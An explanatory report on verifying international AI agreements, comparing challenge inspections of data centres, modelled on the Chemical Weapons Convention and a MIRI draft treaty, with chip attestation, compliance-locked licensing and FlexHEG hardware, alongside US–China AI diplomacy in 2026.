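# Challenge inspections and chip-based monitoring in the verification of AI agreements

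## What an AI agreement would have to check, and the two ways of checking it

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence would need it for the same reason arms treaties do: a government that restrains its own laboratories while a rival secretly carries on has given something up for nothing. There are two broad ways to check. Inspectors can visit sites, as they do at nuclear plants, or computing hardware can be equipped to report remotely where it is and what it has been running. It is an open question whether such hardware could make inspectors unnecessary or would only help them decide where to go, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of cheating involved.

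### Why an agreement would regulate chips

A developer trains an AI model by running a program that processes an enormous amount of text or other data and gradually adjusts the model's billions of numerical settings. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips are processors that do many of these multiplications at once. A cluster is a set of AI chips wired together so they can share one job, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power and cooling.

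Rough arithmetic shows why training a large model takes thousands of chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), an engineering survey of proposed controls. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, can theoretically do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a long training run. At that lower rate, a single H100 would need 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) seconds, or about 800 years, to reach the threshold, while 3,000 of them would need a little over three months.

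*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research institute RAND, uses a similar threshold. It defines "large-scale" computing as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. Leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so a treaty could set a far higher threshold that would exclude universities and small firms.

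Chips are easier for an agreement to monitor than the other things AI needs. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a disk, and electricity has too many other uses. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and few firms can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the United Nations' views. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a large group led from Oxford, also focuses on chips. It adds that a state's detailed computing activity is mostly invisible to other states unless that state cooperates. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what it has computed.

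This reasoning has two weak points. One is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a given capability takes less hardware each year. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely, but verification can be used to monitor the frontier while defences catch up. The other is that a training run may not need one big building. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers will be able to spread a run over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that small data centres would need checking too. Baker and colleagues partly address this by counting scattered chips as one cluster if a single entity controls them. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't make scattered chips easier to find.

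Governments might require developers to test whether a model can help with weapons before releasing it, to disclose every model above a certain size, or to stop work on a model whose risks nobody can manage. For each of these rules, a verifier would have to answer much the same factual question: what did these chips run, on what data, and what came out? Verification cannot show whether obeying a rule makes anybody safer.

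### Three things to establish and four ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security. The Prover is the party trying to show that it complies, which in a treaty would usually be a government answering for the companies on its territory. The Verifier is the party that checks, which could be the rival government or an international agency. The Prover first declares, in confidence, which large clusters exist, who owns them and what they have been doing. The ownership part could take the form of a chip registry, a record of each chip's identity, owner and declared location. The Verifier then has to establish three things.

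- Declared uses are truthful. If a laboratory declares that it trained a certain model with certain code and data, it really did so. (The Verifier must also check that the honestly declared activity obeys the rules. A company might openly declare a product launch and hope that nobody notices the missing safety approval.)
- Known sites are fully accounted for. The declared work has to explain all the computing that a site's chips could have done, because a secret training run would fit into any large gap.
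- No large hidden site exists. This covers a standalone facility that nobody declared, and also an extra cluster tucked away inside a data centre that the Verifier already knows about.

If all three hold, then by plain logic no large-scale use of chips has broken the rules. The trouble is that all three have to hold. A government that wants to cheat needs only one route and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the smallest of the separate chances:

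P(detection) ≈ min(P(false declaration caught), P(gap at a known site caught), P(hidden site caught)).

Suppose, for illustration, that these stand at 95, 90 and 20 per cent. The regime as a whole is then worth about 20 per cent, and money spent on raising the 95 to 99 is wasted. Baker and colleagues point out one exception. A patient cheat could combine several violations that are each too small to count as large-scale, such as some unexplained hours at a declared site and a small hidden site. They suggest setting the threshold for each check well below the threshold for the agreement, for instance at half.

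This scheme sorts violations by what the Verifier would need to know. To judge a particular tool, it helps to sort them also by what the violator physically does, and there are four main possibilities.

1. A false report from a known site. The chips are where they should be and in working order, but the operator lies about the job. It declares three months of answering customers' questions when the cluster spent one of them training a forbidden model.
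2. A tampered chip. Someone alters the hardware or its built-in software so that the chip's own reports can no longer be trusted. Merely switching off an optional security function counts as well.
3. A chip moved elsewhere. The chip was registered at one address and now works at another, perhaps in another country, while the paperwork stays as it was.
4. A cluster that was never declared. Its chips may have come through smugglers or from a factory outside the agreement, and may never have appeared in any registry.

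In practice, these four would overlap. Operators would seldom have reason to tamper with a chip except to make a false report believable or to make a moved chip appear to be in its original location. Moved chips have to end up somewhere, and an undeclared cluster is the obvious place. The four still need to be distinguished, because a tool that works very well against one can be worthless against another. For example, a report signed with a secret key inside a chip might expose an operator's lie about a training run, but it gives the Verifier no information about a chip that was never part of the scheme.

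### Inspectors and hardware

A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly timed visit to a declared site and requires no suspicion of a violation. A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site, declared or not, that one party demands at short notice under the agreement. Challenge inspections are much more intrusive because the hosts have little time to prepare and may not want to discuss the site at all.

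A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to an AI chip that helps show or enforce how and where the chip is used. Examples include signed reports and remote checks of a chip's location. Off-chip monitors are related but separate devices, such as power meters or taps on network cables, that observe the chips from outside. Engineers might fit them to existing data centres.

Baker and colleagues divide the possible methods into six "layers", each meant to be able to check compliance on its own once fully developed. One uses functions inside the chips, two use off-chip monitors (network taps and sensors), and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. Site inspection is included in other layers to make them trustworthy, rather than listed as a layer of its own. Chips with tamper-evident security, for example, still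 need random inspections because someone has to look for the visible traces that interference leaves. Only tamper-proof chips, which resist interference or stop working, would not need them.

Those random visits are routine inspections, however, and the need for them does not show that hardware also needs challenge inspections. The closest thing to a challenge inspection in the paper is in its list of responses to ambiguous evidence. The Verifier could ask for clarification, then carry out a "focused investigation", then demand more intrusive checks on a narrow point, and then call for a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose partial penalties. This kind of inspection happens because another method has raised a doubt.

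A backstop is a method the parties use when another method fails or raises doubt, while a substitute makes the other method unnecessary. If inspectors visit a site because its chips have stopped responding to location checks, the visit is a backstop to the checks. The checks would be a substitute for visits if they were so good that a visit could never add anything.

Monitoring built into hardware is an attractive alternative to inspections. The Scientific Advisory Board notes that built-in mechanisms would not depend on an auditor's capacity to follow the growing number of AI uses, and that they appeal most where rivals cannot agree on a third party they all trust. They could also spare a host from having foreign officials walk around equipment that holds its most valuable secrets. However, they would miss an undeclared cluster, because it would send no reports.

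Inspections probably could not replace monitoring hardware. Inspectors can count chips, open cabinets, and enter buildings that no registry lists. But they cannot be everywhere, and they cannot tell by looking at a server whether it trained a forbidden model months earlier. Without records from a device they trust, they would have little evidence for checking the operator's account of the past year.

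Much of the hardware in this comparison does not exist yet. Ansari sorts twenty proposed mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature, including meters inside the chip that count its operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. The experts whom the Scientific Advisory Board consulted gave a wider range of estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

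Harack and colleagues sound more confident. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. The estimates differ partly because the Oxford group's plan does not depend on the slow replacement of the world's chips with a new generation. It would put narrow-purpose monitoring devices into data centres and have both sides vet a separate facility, which would analyse the resulting data without exposing anyone's secrets. But installing equipment inside a rival's data centres and persuading both governments to trust it could also be slow.

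### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No international AI agreement with inspection rights appears to be in force. In April 2026 Ansari described international proposals for controlling computing power as still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and nothing the United States and China announced in the autumn was close to a treaty with inspectors. The domestic arrangements Ansari reviews in the EU, the United States and Britain relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. President Trump's administration revoked the American reporting order in January 2025.

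Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September and urged safeguards on AI at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished their talks without a formal AI agreement. Late on the last evening, the White House published a list of outcomes that included a regular dialogue on AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence", and a communication channel for serious incidents. China confirmed both in a brief notice, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which put the next round of the dialogue in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts quoted in CBS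 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups worth having. The incident channel lets a government report a problem if it chooses to, but gives neither side a right to check the other.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions, limits on computing or inspections. Neither government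 has explained how the understanding would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted a week later.

The pledge would be hard to verify, because a record of what a data centre's chips computed would not show whether an officer approved a strike. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the hardest to verify of the agreements they examine, with only limited verification possible even after five years of work. Limits on large-scale training would be far easier for both inspectors and hardware to check, but the two governments have announced none. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence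 because it was trying to build its own. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business is mostly tariffs.

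## What a short-notice inspection of a computing site can establish

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best guide to how a challenge inspection would go, since there is no AI agreement to draw on. The convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the timetable, and proposals for AI agreements borrow freely from it. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), no member had ever used the procedure as of June 2026, although governments have accused one another of violations. Members may never have used it because the threat of inspection deters cheating, or because governments find the threat too provocative to carry out.

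The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to work on superhuman AI, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by the draft's arithmetic, would take about two years to reach the banned level, so anything smaller would be too slow to be worth hiding. Each country would file a register of its clusters within 120 days, with locations, connections and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would compare what they found with that register.

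### Requesting and approving the visit

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state requesting a challenge inspection names the site, the suspected violation and the information behind its suspicion. The inspection then goes ahead, even if the accused state objects, unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

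The MIRI draft reverses this default. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of a council that initially has two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* confirms that the council acts unanimously. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The host must also approve the individual inspectors. It has to open the site within 24 hours of the council's call, but a host with a seat on the council would learn of the request earlier, during the council's discussion.

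The clause would work well against a third country that Washington and Beijing both distrusted. Between the two of them, an inspection would in effect require the consent of the country being inspected. One argument for this drafting is that neither power is likely to sign a treaty that lets others inspect its laboratories against its will. The draft also lets each keep monitoring the other with its own intelligence services. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. That would create a much stronger right of inspection, but it would probably also make the treaty much harder to get signed.

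The other side would learn only a little from a veto, because governments have reasons to keep foreigners out of even a fully compliant military data centre.

### The hours before anyone gets in

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host at least 12 hours' notice of the location before inspectors reach the country. After they arrive, the host has up to 12 hours before it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and up to 108 hours before it must let anyone inside. At an undeclared site, five days can therefore pass between notice and entry, and no one has to monitor the exits for the first day. At most declared sites, the wait is about 39 hours if the host gets the minimum notice. Chemical inspectors can tolerate some delay because residues linger, and they may take air, soil and wipe samples at the perimeter while they wait.

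At a computing site, the damage a delay does depends on what the host wants to hide. The times below are rough estimates.

| What the host might remove | Time needed | What inspectors would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Building, grid connection, transformers | Months | The upper limit on how many chips the site could run |
| Cooling plant and pipework | Weeks | An independent check on that limit |
| Cabling between thousands of chips | Days | Evidence that the chips could share one large job |
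| 12,500 servers (100,000 chips) | Days to weeks | The cluster itself |
| Three servers (24 chips) | An hour or two | The cluster itself |
| Logs, code and trained models | Minutes | Evidence of what the chips computed |

A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg. Three of them exceed the MIRI threshold and fit in a van. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the servers alone weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or about eighty lorry-loads, and technicians would have to disconnect everything before moving it.

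Data is much easier to move. The numerical settings of a trained model are called its weights, and whoever has a copy of them has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A network link carrying 100 gigabits a second could send them to another city in under three minutes. If the disks are encrypted, the operator can make everything on them unreadable by destroying the key.

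Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they secure the exits. Under the chemical rules, they log and photograph traffic and may inspect departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. That limit may be tolerable at a chemical plant, but at a data centre it would let an engineer carry out a forbidden model on a small storage device. From the moment of the council's call, the stricter MIRI draft lets officials watch the site and inspect any person or vehicle leaving it, but its inspection clause doesn't mention the network link. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that both sides might also want to monitor network traffic to prevent improper transfers of model weights, but doesn't work out how.

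The host would have less of a head start at a site with permanent monitoring, which an undeclared site would lack. According to the same study, a data centre's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to stop chip theft if both sides could monitor them, and this joint monitoring could be in place within two years.

### Counting chips

Once inside, inspectors would look first for chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors might check at a declared data centre, starting with whether the chips' identifiers match the declared inventory, whether the models are approved and whether the chips' total capacity is within the limit. An unlisted serial number means that a chip has come from somewhere it shouldn't have, while a missing one means that a chip has gone to another site, which inspectors would then also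 have to consider. They might also examine a few chips for tampering.

At an undeclared site, inspectors can establish a violation just by counting the chips. Under the MIRI draft, 17 H100s in an unregistered warehouse are a violation regardless of what they have been used for.

Counting every chip at a large site could take longer than an inspection allows. If a pair of inspectors needs five minutes to open a server and read the labels of its eight chips, a site with 10,000 chips would take them 104 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Reading the serial numbers through the servers' software would be much quicker, but the host controls that software. Inspectors could also save time by working in several pairs or by checking a random sample. If one server in twenty contains unregistered chips, opening 60 at random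 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such server.

Inspectors can sample only the servers that the host admits to having. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a host could evade a count by putting chips in areas that supposedly contain none, building secret rooms, or moving equipment out of each hall before the inspectors arrive and into one they have finished with. To catch equipment being moved, inspectors can check whatever leaves a room they haven't yet seen and leave cameras running in rooms they have already inspected. Baker and colleagues add that checks on a building's design could rule out hidden rooms. A host might also claim that it has just shipped out the chips the inspectors want to see, so the 2023 study suggests requiring data centres to hold chips for a minimum period after delivery.

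### Power, cooling and cables

A site's power and cooling equipment is the hardest to hide, and it limits how much computing the site can do. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a building that can deliver 10 megawatts to its servers can run at most about 8,000 H100s at full speed. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling plant must be large enough to remove it. Inspectors who find 10 megawatts of cooling in a building described as a warehouse would have reason to ask what it is for.

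The ceiling can also clear a site of suspicion. A building that can supply only 100 kilowatts to its servers can power about 80 H100s, which at their realistic speed would need ten years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Inspectors could establish this in an afternoon without touching a computer.

A site's power supply gives only an upper limit on its computing capacity, because data centres often have spare power. The estimate also depends on the age of the chips, since newer ones do more work per kilowatt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a mixture of old and new chips, or of AI chips and ordinary ones, complicates the estimate. Power is also not a useful indicator near the MIRI threshold, because 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, which many workshops could supply.

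Inspectors can tell from the cabling whether chips can work together. The MIRI draft treats chips in different places as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, so inspectors could check network equipment against the treaty's threshold. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors who find only slow links can be fairly confident that the site, as wired that day, is not suited to large-scale training, but technicians can install faster links after the inspectors leave.

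### Logs and interviews

None of this establishes what the chips did months earlier. For that, inspectors need records, such as the log of jobs run on the cluster, the training code and the notes developers keep during a long training run. The host has had at least a day to edit these records. Wasil and colleagues name doctored logs and concealed hardware as the obvious ways to defeat a data-centre inspection.

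A forger has to make the records agree with one another, including those held outside the building. If the job log shows the cluster idle in March but the electricity company's meter shows it at full load, one of the records is wrong. Inspectors can similarly check the number of servers against equipment suppliers' invoices. But a false entry that swaps one demanding job for another would leave the electricity bill much the same. Wasil and colleagues accept that inspections could probably detect unauthorised training only if the agreement also required chips that keep activity logs, a hardware-enabled mechanism.

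Inspectors can learn about past activity from staff, whose memories are harder to erase than logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview a site's personnel, a precedent that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends for AI. A technician may remember being told to recable a hall overnight, or which team was using the cluster in March. The host can coach witnesses, intimidate them or send them away, and they are likely to speak less freely if an official from their own government sits in on the interview. The MIRI draft tries to counter this with anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

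Recent work in Syria shows how much documents and testimony can add when the host cooperates. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, has been checking whether Syria's past declarations were complete. The OPCW (2026) reported that since March 2025 its staff had visited 20 locations, interviewed weapons experts, taken 19 samples and collected roughly 6,000 documents. Syrian officials then handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 further pages. In May 2026 the teams reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). These were not challenge inspections, since the Syrian authorities supported the visits and supplied most of the paperwork. A host with something to hide would hand over less, and it could delete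 files more easily than it could get rid of bombs.

### Does forbidden computation leave a physical trace?

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argued that inspectors at an AI data centre would find "no physical traces distinguishing between permitted and prohibited computations". She contrasted this with nuclear inspections, which can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Reactor fuel is usually 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons material is about 90 per cent. Enrichment plants also shed microscopic particles, and an operator can't be sure of removing them all, even by scrubbing the whole building. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle months later.

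A chip's work leaves no physical trace that would identify the job. The chip multiplies numbers in the same way for a permitted model and a forbidden one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains where the nuclear analogy fails. An AI chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, but the chip processes data. Inspectors at a computing site can count the chips, but they have no material like uranium to test.

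The claim holds for a finished computation on permitted hardware, but it is too strong as a general verdict on inspections. Many plausible rules concern the hardware, so the physical evidence is itself the violation: an unregistered cluster, too many chips, or fast cables where the agreement permits only slow ones. Computation also leaves physical traces in storage, including weights, intermediate copies and logs. The host can destroy these in minutes, whereas nobody can reliably remove uranium dust.

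Inspectors probably wouldn't catch a training run in progress, because the operator can save the run's state and stop it within minutes of the notice. A sudden fall in the site's electricity use would look suspicious, so an operator careful to hide the run would switch the chips to a permitted job.

### Managed access

Inspectors don't need to see most of what a data centre contains. The model weights stored there may be a company's most valuable asset, and a rival's inspector who copied them would have stolen the product. The same disks may hold hospital records, bank transactions and the private conversations of millions of people. Managed access is the set of rules that lets inspectors answer their question while the host shields unrelated secrets.

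The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and make inspectors choose a limited number of buildings or rooms at random. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it covers is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

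These rules would be close to useless for checking computation if they were copied word for word into an AI agreement. Inspectors at a chemical plant can do their work with the computers logged off, but at a data centre this would remove the main evidence of what the computers have been doing. An AI version would need to specify what stays visible. The host could reasonably show serial numbers, power equipment and network ports in full, since they reveal little about any customer. It could also show job records with the customers' names covered, but would normally keep the contents of weights and data files closed.

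Wasil and colleagues describe the aim as giving inspectors enough access to show that no unauthorised training is under way, but not enough to see exactly what tasks the chips are performing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further in protecting the host's trade secrets, suggesting that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone had interfered with their remote monitoring. But inspectors would then learn about past computation only through the monitoring equipment.

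The MIRI draft leaves most of this to be negotiated. It requires inspectors to protect the host's sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. For routine monitoring, it allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive facilities. Inspectors could then have the least access to the sites where a government would most plausibly hide a forbidden project.

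### What the inspectors can report

Chemical weapons inspectors must send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and show the host a draft of the final one within 20 days. The report covers the facts they found and how far the host cooperated. The host's cooperation matters at a computing site because the most telling finding there may be a wiped disk or a hall the team never entered. Either would give the other side grounds to make further demands, even though it wouldn't prove a violation.

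Under the MIRI draft, the council, which acts by consensus, decides whether the facts amount to a violation, so an accused member could apparently block a ruling against it as well as the inspection itself. But the agreement's technical body must pass all inspection results to both the United States and China, so neither could keep the findings from the other.

### Cost, staff and coverage

Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Ansari's survey also cites a framework for auditing AI companies whose highest level combines short-notice visits with signed reports from chips, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework describes that level as not yet feasible. These judgements are compatible because inspectors can visit a site without new technology, but would need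 it to get a reliable account of the site's past computing.

Qualified inspectors are scarce. An inspection team would need to understand data-centre engineering, AI training and how people falsify records, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people have expertise in both AI and auditing. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team. If an AI agreement kept that rule, an inspection that the United States requested in China could use neither American nor Chinese experts, which would exclude much of the world's frontier AI talent. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by allowing anyone whom both sides have approved, but this gives the host a say in who inspects it.

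The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on each country's territory, close to the 18 on-site inspections a year under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty. If an inspection lasted the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, a site inspected once would have inspectors inside it for about 1 per cent of the year. The operator could break the rules the rest of the time if it could hide the evidence before inspectors arrived. The draft therefore requires continuous verification at declared sites, through resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and, eventually, the chips themselves, rather than relying on challenge inspections there.

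Inspectors have nothing comparable to rely on at undeclared sites, and they first have to be told where to go. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a deliberately hidden facility of even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal but impossible to rule out with full confidence. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers it much easier to hide a cluster in an ordinary industrial building than under the sea. Neighbours might notice nothing unusual about such a building. A request for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention should include the site's coordinates, to the nearest second if possible. Under a similar rule, a government that suspects only that a cluster is somewhere in a large province could not complete a request.

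## Signed reports from chips, and inspection for tampering

Inspectors at a data centre can count its chips, but the host controls most of the records of what those chips did in earlier months. Attestation could produce records that the host cannot rewrite. An attestation is a report of what a chip is or what software it runs, signed with a secret key held in the chip. Some designs also make a chip stop working unless it has permission, which would make a hidden cluster nearly worthless even if no inspector found it. Both methods fail if someone has altered the chip, and checking for that still requires people on site.

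### How a chip signs a report

A digital signature uses a pair of very large numbers called keys, one secret and one public. The holder of the secret key combines it with a message to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Attestation on Nvidia's data-centre chips works roughly like this.

1. The manufacturer fixes a secret key into the chip during production and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
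2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its built-in software, or firmware, and loads only approved versions. This is secure boot.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and settings it has loaded. The fingerprint is a short string of digits, and any change to the software produces a different string.
4. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip puts this number and the fingerprints into a report and signs it with a key it holds, as *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI services, describes. The fresh number stops the owner from sending in an old report from a day when everything was in order.
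5. The verifier checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the manufacturer, and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.

The manufacturer normally decides which firmware is approved. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could transfer this authority to the verifier by cancelling the manufacturer's approval key. Secure boot is optional on much current hardware, and the owner must also not be able to switch it off unnoticed.

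Chip companies developed these features mainly for confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data while a computer is working on it, so that the cloud company that owns the computer can't read it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the chip releases the encryption keys for a session only after attestation succeeds. Two parties who distrust each other can use the same arrangement. A verifier could run a secret safety test on a developer's secret model, and each side would see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

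A report on the firmware doesn't show what job the chip ran, so Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates. The developer would declare whether a job is training a model or running a finished one, and where in memory the model's weights and data will be. The approved system software would check the declaration against what the chip is doing and sign a certificate. A certificate could confirm, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are already working on signed records of how a developer trained a model. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends attestation to the properties of large generative models.

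The checking is the hard part, because a developer could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as ordinary output. Baker and colleagues list recognising disguised code and data as an unsolved problem.

Developers could also delete an incriminating certificate. One remedy is for the chip to count the certificates it issues, using a counter that can only go up. If the chip signs a statement that it has issued 41 certificates and the developer produces 40, one is missing. Another remedy is to compare the computing time the certificates account for with the total the chips could have supplied.

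In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a less demanding kind of record. The firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of each training run. Inspectors would then collect the snapshots from a random sample of chips and check that the transcripts could have produced them. The scheme therefore relied on physical access to chips from the start.

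### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone or something holding the secret key signed this exact report after the verifier sent its random number. The verifier must make several further assumptions to conclude that a particular chip was running approved software.

A signed report can be trusted only if the signing key never left the chip. Anyone with a copy of the key could put a valid signature on a false report about what the chip was doing.

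The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. A factory that generates keys could keep copies. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key could certify chips that do not exist, or approve firmware with a hidden function. A Chinese verifier might reasonably doubt Nvidia's assurances about American data centres, and an American verifier would have similar doubts about Huawei, which has announced or built its own version of confidential computing.

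Even an honest factory will reproduce any flaw or deliberate back door in the design it receives. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an outside study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and the researchers had to reconstruct how its parts fit together. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could take apart a random sample of chips, scan them layer by layer and compare the results with the official design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so this would be slow unless many laboratories worked in parallel. The scans would show only whether the sampled chips matched the design, so experts would still have to check the design itself for back doors.

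Confidential computing isn't designed to resist someone who can physically attack the machine, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI overlap. Users therefore have to judge the building's security separately from the signature, and they generally rely on the cloud company to keep intruders away from the hardware. This works commercially because the cloud company has a reputation to protect. Under a treaty, however, the data centre's operator is the party whose honesty is in doubt, and its government may be helping it cheat.

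A signature doesn't show where the chip is either, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes about Nvidia's system. A chip moved to another country could keep sending genuine reports.

### Chips that need permission to run

A compliance-locked chip does not run, or runs more slowly, unless it has proof that its use is permitted. It could therefore help the verifier even in an undeclared cluster that never sends a report.

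The usual proposal is offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists it among four mechanisms that hardware could support. A licence is a signed message that allows a chip to work for a limited time or number of operations. The verifier would renew it after seeing acceptable workload certificates. In a version Ansari describes, a chip without a current licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, 3,000 H100s would need about 26 years to reach the EU's threshold, instead of a little over three months.

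Among hardware mechanisms, the case for replacing challenge inspections is strongest for chip licences that expire. A government could hide an unregistered cluster inside a mountain and refuse all inspections, but it would gain almost nothing from the cluster once the licences ran out, even if the verifier never knew the cluster existed.

Any country that can withhold licences can also shut down another country's data centres. Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable, and regards the objection as more political than technical. One proposed safeguard would require several governments to approve any refusal. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the host country issues licences to its own chips from a small, known set of machines, and the verifier monitors all communication with those machines. The verifier would learn of every licence but couldn't block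 any. A hidden cluster could still run, but only if the verifier could see the host issuing its licences.

### FlexHEGs

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a more ambitious design for the same purposes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) introduces it as a guarantee processor combined with a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small separate computer that monitors the AI chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. It can sign a certificate that the work met a rule, such as a limit on total training operations, without revealing anything else about the model. The governments involved could later approve new rules.

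Petrie and Aarne favour a version in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The AI chip then needs less trust, because its owner can't give it work by any other route. The guarantee processor can also encrypt traffic so that only approved chips can read it, which would limit how many chips could join a training run. Since the guarantee processor is small and doesn't need to be especially fast, its makers could publish the design for rivals to examine, which Nvidia is unlikely to do with its best AI chip.

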